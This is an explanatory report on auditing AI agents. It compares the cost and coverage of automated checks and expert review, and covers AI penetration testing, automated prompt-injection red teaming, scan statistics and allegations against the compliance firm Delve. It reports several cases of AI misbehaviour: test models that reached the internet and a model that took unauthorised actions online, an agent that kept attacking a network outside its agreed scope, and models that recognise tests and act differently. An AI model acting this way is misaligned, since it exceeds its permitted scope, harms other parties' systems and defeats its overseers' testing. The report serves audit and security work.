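Later tests cost even less, though in easier conditions. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reported that an agent took over four of the five machines in GOAD, a deliberately vulnerable practice network, for about $28.50. In October, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reported 31 confirmed findings on the same network for $112.40, or $3.63 each. That agent used a harness, which is software that organises a model's steps and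 tools. Without it, the same model made only 18 confirmed findings and cost $148.60, partly because it pursued flaws that did not exist.

The October paper estimates that a junior tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for the same coverage. That estimate rests on assumed hours and rates, and the paper cautions that agents do better on a network built to be broken into than they would on a real one. Even if the agent cost ten times as much as stated, it would be no more expensive than the junior tester. Beyond that coverage, a client would be paying for advice on repairs and a person to explain the results.

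### Keeping test agents contained

An agent that can break into a practice network may also break into a real one. In all four incidents that Anthropic found, the models were taking hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July and encouraged other AI labs to review their own tests.

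Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given a model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring, strengthened its closed test environments and tightened controls on training, according to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

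Supervising an agent can easily cost more than running it. During the university trial, a member of the research team watched every agent constantly and could shut it down, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours in total and used $291 of computing. Two people watching for 16 hours at $100 an hour each, the rate for the developer's staff in the refund example, would cost $3,200. The watchers never had to step in because no agent left the agreed scope, but a client with a live system would be unwise to do without them.

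Testing a sealed copy of the system requires less supervision, but someone has to build the copy and confirm that it has no route to the internet. That last step failed in the tests of Anthropic's models. An auditor's quote for testing with agents should include this work.

### What automation does to the bill

The refund agent's audit costs $72,400 before retests, including $60,000 for 30 auditor days. If software cut those days by 40%, the client would save $24,000 and pay $48,400. The 40% is an assumption, and the invented breakdown below shows one way to reach it.

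| Work | Auditor days, mostly by hand | Auditor days, with more automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scope, threat model and access terms | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence of controls | 9 | 3 |
| Code and configuration | 6 | 2 |
| Attacks on the agent | 7 | 3 |
| Checking findings | 2 | 5 |
| Report | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **18** |

Checking findings takes more than twice as long, because the software produces more of them. If checking false alarms took another five days, the saving would fall from $24,000 to $14,000.

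Automation may also add work for the developer, since FedRAMP's pilots suggest that connecting systems to automated checks takes a good deal of engineering time. Ten extra staff days would cost $8,000, a third of the $24,000. A developer that repeats the audit every year would pay most of this only once, so automation is worth more to firms that expect regular audits than to firms that need a single report. If the auditor charges a fixed price, the developer saves nothing until competition brings that price down.

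Brundage and colleagues warn that in frontier audits, extra computing can use up everything that automation saves. This is unlikely for the refund agent, because the $24,000 saved would buy 480,000 probes, far more than anyone could usefully send to a shop's chatbot. But the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, nearly 17 times that saving, and the investigators still had questions they could not answer. An auditor looking for rare failures in a frontier model can always use more computing, and would probably spend any savings on a deeper search.

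## What do automated checks miss, and what do experts miss?

Automated checks mostly miss flaws that nobody thought to test for and those visible only to someone who understands how the parts of a system fit together. Experts mostly miss rare failures and variations they don't have time to try. Recent trials comparing the two broadly support this division, although newer models find many flaws that only experts used to catch.

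### Penetration testing

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial with 40 testers, matched in pairs by experience. The researchers gave an AI agent to a randomly chosen member of each pair, and also ran the agent by itself. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice network, which had a public-facing zone and several internal networks behind it. Each finding earned between one point, for harmless information, and eight, for taking over a machine completely.

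| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid findings (average) | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Score (average) | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Best individual score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Found flaws on the internal networks | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

Working alone, the agent beat the average of both groups and would rank near the top by number of findings. But it never got past the public-facing zone, so a client worried about an internal database would have learned more from any of the three unaided testers who got inside.

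Each approach missed flaws that another found. The researchers counted 128 distinct findings. Unaided testers made 16 that nobody with AI made, including 11 rated high or critical. Testers with AI made 58 that no unaided tester made, and the AI agent working alone made eight that no tester made.

Testers with AI also took 505 actions against targets outside the agreed scope, while unaided testers took eight. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the problem was common among the others too. On a live network, such actions could hit another company's systems. The researchers ran the agent on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it seldom refuses security work, so a stronger model might have got further inside.

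The 2025 university trial reported by Lin and colleagues shows how much can depend on tools. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS missed this because it could not operate a graphical interface. Six professionals found a flaw in a server's management console. None of them found the same flaw in an older server, because their browsers refused to open its outdated page. ARTEMIS reached the page from the command line, ignored the security warning and got in. Since then, agents that can operate a browser should have closed much of the gap in using graphical interfaces.

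### Red teaming

Automation most clearly outperforms human experts at writing prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition and had GPT-Red write its own attacks to replace the human-written ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

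Part of this advantage comes from practising on the target. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it first, and clearly better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them.

GPT-Red also invented a type of attack, which another team discovered at around the same time. The attack uses text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as a conclusion it has already reached. Software can therefore do more than replay known attacks, but people had supplied the scenario, the goal and the place where the hostile text would go. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss, and their comparison did not test for this. Few auditors could build such a tool, since training it took about as much computing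 as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

Older data show a similar pattern. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people on 30 online puzzles that involved tricking a language model. People who used at least some automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for people working entirely by hand. But people chose their own methods, so those who used automation may have been better attackers to begin with. On some puzzles that needed a creative idea, successful manual attackers were about five times faster than those who used automation.

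### Code review

In June 2025, SRLabs wrote that most of the critical flaws its auditors found had escaped every AI tool it used. The tools failed on logical errors that ran across several functions or files, and on cases where one part of the code relied on a security assumption that another part broke.

Yang, Yang and colleagues found in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) that newer models do much better but still struggle most with the same kinds of flaw. They gave eight models 265 real code changes, each linked to a known vulnerability in widely used software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The models could read the rest of the code but got no hint about the flaw, and they earned credit only for explaining its cause.

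The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78% of the flaws, and the weakest found 33%. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were close behind Grok 4.6. Models improved quickly between versions. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, while GPT-5.6 sol found only four that GPT-6 sol missed.

On average, the models found about half of the logic errors and nearly three quarters of the memory errors. They found about seven in ten flaws when the cause was in a single file, but fewer than four in ten when it involved five or more files. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws.

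In 68% of the misses, the model flagged the right file but described the wrong problem. An auditor who followed up on such a report might notice the real flaw, or might disprove the model's explanation and move on.

Tools built for security review had mixed results. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered one model's detection rate by 8 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised another model's rate by about 8 points, at roughly ten times the cost, and caught six of the flaws that all eight models had missed.

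Neither source can show whether people or models review code better. SRLabs counted flaws that its auditors had found, so by definition the auditors missed none of them. Yang and colleagues used flaws that developers had already let into their products, so the original human reviewers had missed all of them. A fair comparison would have experts and models review the same unreviewed code.

### Why software misses flaws

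Automated attackers do best on the kinds of attack they were trained on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that training raised its attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on familiar kinds of goal, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones.

Automated attacks can also lack variety. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most automated prompt-injection attackers aim for the highest success rate and do not make variety an explicit goal. Such an attacker can keep using one method that works and leave others untried. Wallace and colleagues saw this in early experiments, where attackers trained against a single target often fell back on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many targets at once produced more variety.

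Automated checks also miss flaws in business logic. If a company allows refunds only within 30 days of an order, it shouldn't refund a 90-day-old one. But paying that refund is a normal operation for the refund service, so a tool can flag it as a failure only if somebody has given it the 30-day rule.

Flaws spread across components are difficult to find because the search takes many steps, and no single step looks important. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which tested AI agents on realistic networks, found that exploration and multi-step planning still held the agents back. In popular applications, however, the agents found real vulnerabilities that the test's designers had not listed.

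When an AI agent misses a flaw, the difficulty is often working out where to look. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that professionals had found and the AI agent ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the agent hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once, so it had the skill to exploit them. With weaker hints, it tended to report a minor issue on the same machine and move on.

Gaps between policy and practice are even harder to detect automatically. A program can confirm that refunds over $200 need a manager's approval, but it can't easily tell whether the manager reads the requests before approving them. A support worker told the refund agent's auditor about the unchecked nightly import of articles. None of the trials above included staff to interview, so they don't measure how many flaws interviews would reveal.

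### Why experts miss flaws

An expert working in limited time can miss many flaws. In the university trial, the ten professionals together found 49 distinct flaws, but none of them found more than 13, so a client who had hired only one of them would have missed at least 36. One tester noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it, though others reported it. ARTEMIS, by contrast, could assign a separate agent to each lead as soon as it appeared.

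Repeating attacks by hand takes even more time. At two minutes each, sending Netguru's 7,980 probes manually would take 266 hours, or about 33 working days, and cost roughly $66,500 at the $2,000 day rate in the refund example. An expert could make 240 attempts in a full day. If a failure occurs once in a thousand tries, 240 attempts would miss it 79% of the time, while 7,980 would almost certainly catch it. Experts therefore try only a few versions of an attack and use their judgement to choose them.

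Experts can also miss simple flaws in areas their contract doesn't cover. Chaliasos describes two live cryptographic systems that were exploited in 2026 because nobody had properly completed their initial setup. Audits usually exclude that step, even though a very simple AI prompt detects the mistake. Chaliasos still considers people better at filling gaps in a threat model and deciding which findings matter. His firm sells both human and AI reviews, and its own AI tools missed some bugs that the firm found later.

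### What a clean scan proves

Suppose an automated scan sends 7,980 independent probes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^7,980. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/7,980, or roughly one in 2,700, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below that.

That limit applies to the average over the whole scan. If the probes cover 19 attack families with 420 probes each, clean results in 18 families provide no direct evidence about the nineteenth. The limit for any one family is 3/420, or 0.7%. For 95% confidence in all 19 limits at once, it rises to 1.4%. These higher figures matter more for security because an attacker who discovers the weakest family can use it every time.

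The scan gives no upper limit on how often attacks outside the 19 families could succeed. The refund agent resisted the automated probes sent through its chat window, but the hostile article worked in 15% of runs. More chat probes would not have revealed this weakness.

Probes are also seldom independent. Suppose each family has 21 test cases with 20 rewordings of each. An agent that resists one rewording will probably resist the others, so the 20 rewordings add less information than 20 separate tests would. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of probes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of rewordings and *ρ* is the correlation between their results (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if all the rewordings of a case succeed or fail together).

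| Correlation between rewordings | Equivalent independent probes | Limit for the whole scan | Limit for one family |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7,980 | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 760 | 0.39% | 7% |
| 1 | 399 | 0.75% | 13% |

If the probes are strongly related, a scan could miss an attack family that succeeds once in eight tries. The auditor can't estimate the correlation between probes from a clean scan, because there are no failures to compare. Earlier scans that found failures in similar systems would give a rough estimate.

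Machine-written probes may also differ from what people would type. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models admit to being AI when asked. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. They also found that people's questions were far more diverse than machine-generated ones. A security scan that uses a narrow range of wording could mislead an auditor in the same way, though this study did not test security.

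The judge model can also miss failures. If it misses one in ten at random, the limit for the whole scan rises only from 0.038% to 0.042%. But if it never recognises a certain kind of failure, the scan won't detect that kind however many probes the auditor sends. Two vendors' failure rates are therefore hard to compare unless they used the same probes and judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of safety.

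### Models that recognise a test

These calculations are valid only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That was already doubtful in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

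A model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. But if a model suspected a test in 90% of the 7,980 probes and behaved perfectly in those, only about 800 probes would show its ordinary behaviour. The upper limit on its failure rate after a clean scan would then rise from 0.04% to 0.4%.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) addresses a related concern, monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. Monitors commonly read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, an auditor will find it harder to tell whether the model suspected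 it was being tested.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which they presented Claude models with 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities, invented employees of AI organisations and ordinary members of the public. The tasks stayed the same, and the user's identity had no bearing on the right answer.

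The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. But it was 7 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when they seemed to come from the AI critic Emily Bender.

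In a smaller comparison of 24 models, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, but their behaviour still shifted.

None of the tasks in the study was a penetration test, and Zhong and colleagues did not find the shifts obviously harmful. But Claude Code, the coding tool in the main experiment, gives the model the logged-in user's email address, so auditors may identify themselves unintentionally. As a precaution, they can repeat some of their tests from ordinary customer accounts and compare the results.

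Researchers disagree about whether to rely more on samples of real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors can't trust test environments alone and must sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that having people evaluate random interactions is the answer, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

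For finding security flaws, Steinhardt has the stronger case. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a serious attack, a random sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing none, and any attack it did contain might already have caused harm. Chiodo's approach is better suited to checking a model's everyday conduct, such as whether it cuts corners or falsely reports that it has finished a job. Ordinary use provides many such cases, with fewer signs that the model is being tested.

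## How can automated checks and expert review be combined?

An audit covers one version of a system. If the refund agent's developer adds a store-credit tool a week later, nobody has tested whether a shopper can trick the agent into misusing it. Repeating the whole audit after every change would cost too much, so the developer has to decide which checks to repeat, how often, and whether software or people should do them.

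### Matching the schedule to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Experts would review governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a review of whether the company applied its controls and made sound decisions about risk. Software would monitor behaviour and settings continuously and alert someone when the system departs from what the auditor approved. Claims with higher stakes or weaker assumptions would also be checked more often.

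For the refund agent, an auditor might ask once a year who can approve new tools, and attack the agent again whenever the developer changes the rented model. Every night, software could request a refund on an expired order and confirm that the refund service rejects it.

The price of probes starts to matter when testing is frequent. A full run of 8,000 probes costs $400, so running it every week would cost $20,800 a year, more than the cost of ten auditor days. A weekly run of 1,600 probes plus a full run each quarter would cost about $5,800 a year.

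### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate would list the assumptions behind it and define which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new review. After a material change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the system. Similarly, aviation rules require an organisation to apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

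"Material" is hard to define. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues find no agreement on how large a change in an AI system should trigger recertification. The size of the edit is a poor guide, because rewriting fifty help articles might not affect the refund agent's security, while deleting one line of code could remove the check on an order's age. It would be more useful to ask which safeguards a change could affect.

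AIUC-1 mostly follows a fixed schedule, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes as consisting of quarterly red teaming and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. If a change breaks a safeguard on a random day, the average wait for the next test is about six and a half weeks with quarterly testing, six months with annual testing and 12 hours with nightly testing. On any of these schedules, testing finds the flaw only if the tests cover it.

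A developer that updates its agent every week releases 13 versions a quarter, and the outside testers may attack only one of them. A buyer should therefore ask when the last technical test took place and which version was tested, as well as when the certificate expires.

### Software first

Auditors can save expert time by running software first and giving people whatever it can't settle, but people may still have to do most of the work. AppSec Labs, a testing firm, lists 276 test cases in its methodology. Tools alone handle four of them, tools and people share 77, and people do the remaining 195 (71%) entirely by hand. The firm sells expert testing, so it has an interest in showing that experts are needed, and a count of test cases doesn't show how many hours each takes.

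Experts also need to know what the software skipped. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested security tools on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. The built-in security review in Claude Code is instructed to ignore one class of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. It found 9 of the 20 flaws in those three classes. The same model found 16 when the researchers replaced the built-in instructions with a general audit prompt. An expert who assumed that the built-in review had covered those classes would have missed 11 of the 20 flaws.

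People may also trust the software too much. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns of automation bias, in which reviewers accept authoritative-looking output without checking it, and later stages build on the mistake. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, one tester stopped when the AI agent reported that no viable attacks remained. Another received a similar report, told the agent to search more widely, and broke into the internal networks.

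Working with the same AI agent also made testers' attacks more alike. Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal networks, 12 got in through the same finance application. Two unaided testers broke in through a network gateway, which no AI-assisted tester did. A client who hires several testers for their different approaches may get less variety if the testers all start from one agent's suggestions.

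### Experts first

If experts start without the software's results, they can follow their own ideas, then have software search for variants of whatever they find. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a tool that supports this by running an auditor's prompt on every component of the code, filling in the details each time.

The expert found that a hostile help article could make the refund agent issue a refund. Software could try 300 rewordings of the attack in each of four other places where outsiders supply text, such as product reviews and delivery notes. Those 1,200 probes would cost $60, and any that succeeded could be added to the tests that run after every update.

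The instructions for such a search should ask for every instance of the flaw. Snyk, which sells code-scanning software, warns that AI reviewers may stop after finding one example of a repeated pattern. They can also give different results each time they review the same code, so one clean search is weak evidence that no variants exist.

When expert review comes first, experts spend expensive days on some flaws that a scanner would have found in minutes. The automated variant search that follows looks only for flaws similar to those the experts found, so it won't cover attack routes they never considered.

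### Software as a second reader

SRLabs uses AI to look for vulnerabilities only after its experts have finished their own search, partly because the AI raises many false alarms and partly because the firm worries that relying on AI would weaken its auditors' skills. This order also keeps the AI's findings from influencing where the experts look. However, it saves the experts none of their original work and adds a second set of reports to check.

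A second check should use a different method from the first. Cloudflare argues that a single model tends to look at code the same way each time. Tal and colleagues found that a conventional code scanner and Claude Code together caught 101 of the 108 vulnerabilities, as many as all seven comparable tools combined. The best pair of AI tools caught 89, the same number as the scanner alone. All the researchers work for Snyk, which makes the scanner, so an independent replication would be valuable.

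The successful pair produced 539 reports, or about 27 per application. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take nearly seven hours per application. Many of the reports concerned types of flaw outside the benchmark, so these were not necessarily false alarms.

A sensible compromise for the refund agent is to run conventional scanners first, because they find known flaws quickly. The experts would then attack the system without seeing an AI reviewer's findings, while the AI reviewer examined it separately. Software would search for variants of every flaw that either had found.

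### Supervising an agent during a test

People and software can also work at the same time. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 interventions by their 20 AI-assisted testers. In nearly half, the testers told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth they restricted or stopped it. When the agent stalled on one application, one tester moved it to another, which led to the internal networks. The agent working alone kept attacking the first application and never reached those networks.

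Supervision did not reliably keep the agent within the agreed scope. In one case, the agent suggested attacking a network outside the scope, and the tester selected that option from its list. The agent treated the choice as permission and continued even after recognising that the original scope excluded the network. Yu and colleagues recommend technical limits, such as network controls that block connections to unauthorised machines. Auditors should set these up before the test, because a person can't follow every command a fast agent sends.

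The reports also need to be checked. Reviewers examined 411 candidate findings from the AI-assisted testers and 139 from the unaided ones. They rejected about a quarter of the AI-assisted findings and about a fifth of the unaided ones, so AI assistance added to the reviewers' work mainly by increasing the number of findings.

### Estimating what both missed

When software and experts search separately, auditors can use the overlap in findings to help estimate how many flaws both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology, where researchers mark and release some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that researchers introduced it to software inspection in 1992.

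Suppose software finds 12 flaws in the refund agent and experts find 9, of which 6 are the same. Together they have found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 flaws. The experts found 6 of the software's 12, or half. If they also found half of all the flaws in the system, their 9 findings imply a total of 18:

Estimated total = 12 × 9 / 6 = 18

That leaves 3 unseen. With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. A standard 95% range for the total runs from 15, the number already found, to about 22, so zero to seven flaws could remain unseen. The estimate also depends on the auditor matching the findings correctly. If one matched pair were in fact two different flaws, only 5 would overlap, and the estimated total would rise to about 22, with 16 known and 6 unseen.

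The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are hard for both software and experts to find. If the system had another ten flaws that neither could find, the counts would still be 12, 9 and 6 and the estimate still 18, but the true total would be 28.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) measured this effect by simulating inspections of a document with 30 defects. In the results below, the two inspectors had equal, average ability, and each was nine times as likely to find an easy defect as a hard one.

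| Share of defects that were hard to find | Typical underestimate of the total |
|---|---:|
| None | 3% |
| One third | 33% |
| Two thirds | 60% |

If the estimate for the refund agent were 33% too low, the true total would be 27 flaws, and the audit would have missed 12 instead of 3. It would then have found 56% of the flaws rather than the estimated 83%.

The vulnerabilities studied by Tal and colleagues can be used to test the formula on real code. The scanner found 89 and Claude Code found 85, with 73 in common. The formula gives a total of about 104, fairly close to the 108 on the researchers' list. But it predicts that both tools missed only 2 or 3 vulnerabilities, when they actually missed 7. A small error in the estimated total can therefore mean a large error in the estimated number of missed vulnerabilities, which is the number that matters to the auditor.

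The estimate can also be too high if software finds mainly coding errors and experts find mainly business-logic flaws, because the overlap will be small even when few flaws remain. If the experts see the software's findings before they begin, the overlap will partly reflect what they read. The method therefore suits audits in which software and experts work without seeing each other's results.

When two methods share blind spots, their combined result does not reveal the problem. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs. When the estimate relied on two logs that lost data in the same outages, its 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. When it also used a record of the system's final state, the range contained the true number in 269. An auditor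 could similarly compare the technical findings with a different kind of evidence, such as past incidents or outsiders' bug reports.

*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of capture-recapture estimates the number of defects accurately enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic, because an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision about whether to inspect again. Security auditors have good reason to keep looking when the estimate is high, but a low estimate is not a good reason to stop.

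### Letting risk set the split

The right mix of automated checks and expert review depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. Automated tests can cover most of the risk for a chatbot that answers questions from a shop's public help pages and has no tools or access to customer records. An attacker who tricks it will probably get a wrong or embarrassing answer, which the shop can correct.

If an attacker makes 100 attempts a day on the refund agent, and 15% succeed at $200 each, the shop loses $3,000 a day. If nobody noticed the payments, a flaw that appeared between quarterly tests would cost about $135,000 over the average 45-day wait for the next test. A nightly test that covered the flaw would limit the loss to about one day's refunds. Preventing even that loss would justify paying $2,000 for a day of an auditor's time.

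The illustrative plan below gives the chatbot mostly automated checks and concentrates expert time on the refund agent.

| When | Help-page chatbot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | A small set of probes | The same, plus attempts to obtain forbidden refunds from a dummy account |
| New model, tool or data source | A full set of probes; an expert checks a sample of failures | A full set of probes; an expert attacks the changed parts for two days |
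| Every year | Two expert days | An 18-day audit with scanners, manual attacks and interviews |

If each product had four major changes a year and checking the chatbot's failures took half a day each time, the chatbot would need 4 expert days a year and the refund agent 26. At $2,000 a day, expert review would cost $8,000 a year for the chatbot and $52,000 for the refund agent.

The split between automated checks and expert review can also vary within a product. Software can check whether the refund agent is polite, while experts concentrate on the code that releases money and on every way that text from outsiders can reach the agent. Limiting the damage may also be cheaper than searching more thoroughly for flaws. A cap of $1,000 a day on all refunds would cut the loss in this example from $135,000 to $45,000, provided the cap was in the payment code and not in the agent's instructions.

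Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Eighty-five per cent said they would want some human involvement even if software could do all the technical work, most often to control risk and keep the test within safe limits.

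## When can an audit report be trusted?

Buyers seldom see the work behind an audit report, so they have to assume that the auditor examined real evidence and was free to report bad news. In March 2026, an anonymous writer claimed that neither assumption held for hundreds of reports obtained through Delve, an American startup whose software helps companies get SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. Delve denies the claim.

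### The allegations against Delve

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, writes as an employee of one of Delve's clients. The client had received an email claiming that Delve had exposed its customers' audit reports in a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. People from several client companies then compared what they knew.

DeepDelver's central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that audit firms signed them without checking. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift, DeepDelver alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical. DeepDelver also describes ready-made minutes, which clients could adopt with a click, for board meetings that never took place. Delve's software published a "trust page" listing the client's security measures before the client had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, though the client says it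 only ever had a vulnerability scan.

Delve's price alone should have made buyers suspicious. According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, certification against the security standard ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. At the $2,000 day rate used for the refund agent, 200 hours of testing would cost $50,000, and $6,000 would pay for three days. Automation could explain part of that gap, so a low price doesn't prove fraud, but a buyer could have asked who would do the 200 hours of testing.

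Delve replied on 20 March that compliance platforms commonly give clients a fixed set of controls, so some overlap between reports is normal, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. It called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for finalising their documents. On 3 April, its founders Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, MIT's student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported.

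The defence is partly reasonable, because two companies that adopt the same controls will describe them in similar words. That would not explain identical test results, or conclusions written before anyone had gathered evidence. The auditors' working papers would show who examined what and when, but they are not public.

DeepDelver is not neutral either. The writer admits that the client adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. That partly supports Delve's point about its customers' responsibility, and it gives the client a reason to blame the platform. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

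No court or regulator appears to have published a finding on whether the allegations are true. Kocalar confirmed that Delve and Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it, have separated. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the standards for SOC reports, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises action against any members who broke professional standards and says it refers unlicensed firms to state regulators.

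### LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a former Delve client, suffered a security breach in the same month. It makes an AI gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to models from different suppliers. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. According to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, malware entered LiteLLM's software through a compromised dependency (a package from outside the company) and stole login details from connected systems. The suspected source was an earlier attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner.

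None of this shows that the certificates caused the breach, or that a better audit would have prevented it. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a SOC 2 Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". A careful auditor could have judged LiteLLM's controls on outside packages to be sound a month before an attacker got past them, so the breach is not evidence that Delve's auditors did poor work.

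The breach and the allegations still gave LiteLLM's customers reason to doubt its certificates. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, chief executive Dholakia announced that the company would recertify using Vanta, another compliance platform, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later told customers where to get the new report. Delve offered its clients free re-audits and penetration tests. Clients who doubt Delve's choice of auditor would presumably want to choose the next one themselves.

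### What accountants had warned about

Concern about compliance software is older than the Delve case. MNCPA's *2024 Spring PR Prompts* (2024), guidance from Minnesota's accounting society, refers to a December 2022 alert for peer reviewers, accountants who check other firms' work. One risk was that auditors would rely on information from SOC 2 tools without testing whether the tools worked.

Suppose a platform shows a green tick beside "all staff use two-step login". The software may have queried only one of the company's two login systems, or an employee may have uploaded an old screenshot. An auditor can check the claim by picking 25 names from the payroll and looking each one up in both systems. If the auditor just copies the tick into the report, the report adds no evidence to what the platform already showed.

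Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* appeared in February 2026, a month before the allegations became public. It describes dozens of vendors, some of which promise results in weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a SOC report, so some have built networks of accountants, often small firms, to sign for them. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says any five reports from such a firm are the same apart from the client's logo. Another sign of a rushed report is heavy use of "inquiry", where the auditor asks the client whether a control works and writes down the answer.

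The accountants quoted in the article compete with those networks and openly complain about pressure on their fees. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 reports more accessible, and the accountants agree that pulling data straight from a client's systems is better than collecting dozens of screenshots. The two sides disagree about what the auditor does with the data afterwards.

*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a Journal of Accountancy article on guidance issued in May, explains that an auditor's engagements do not meet professional standards when they have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A reviewer can't detect this from a single file, because a copied report may look fine by itself. Where the risk seems high, reviewers may therefore compare several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm.

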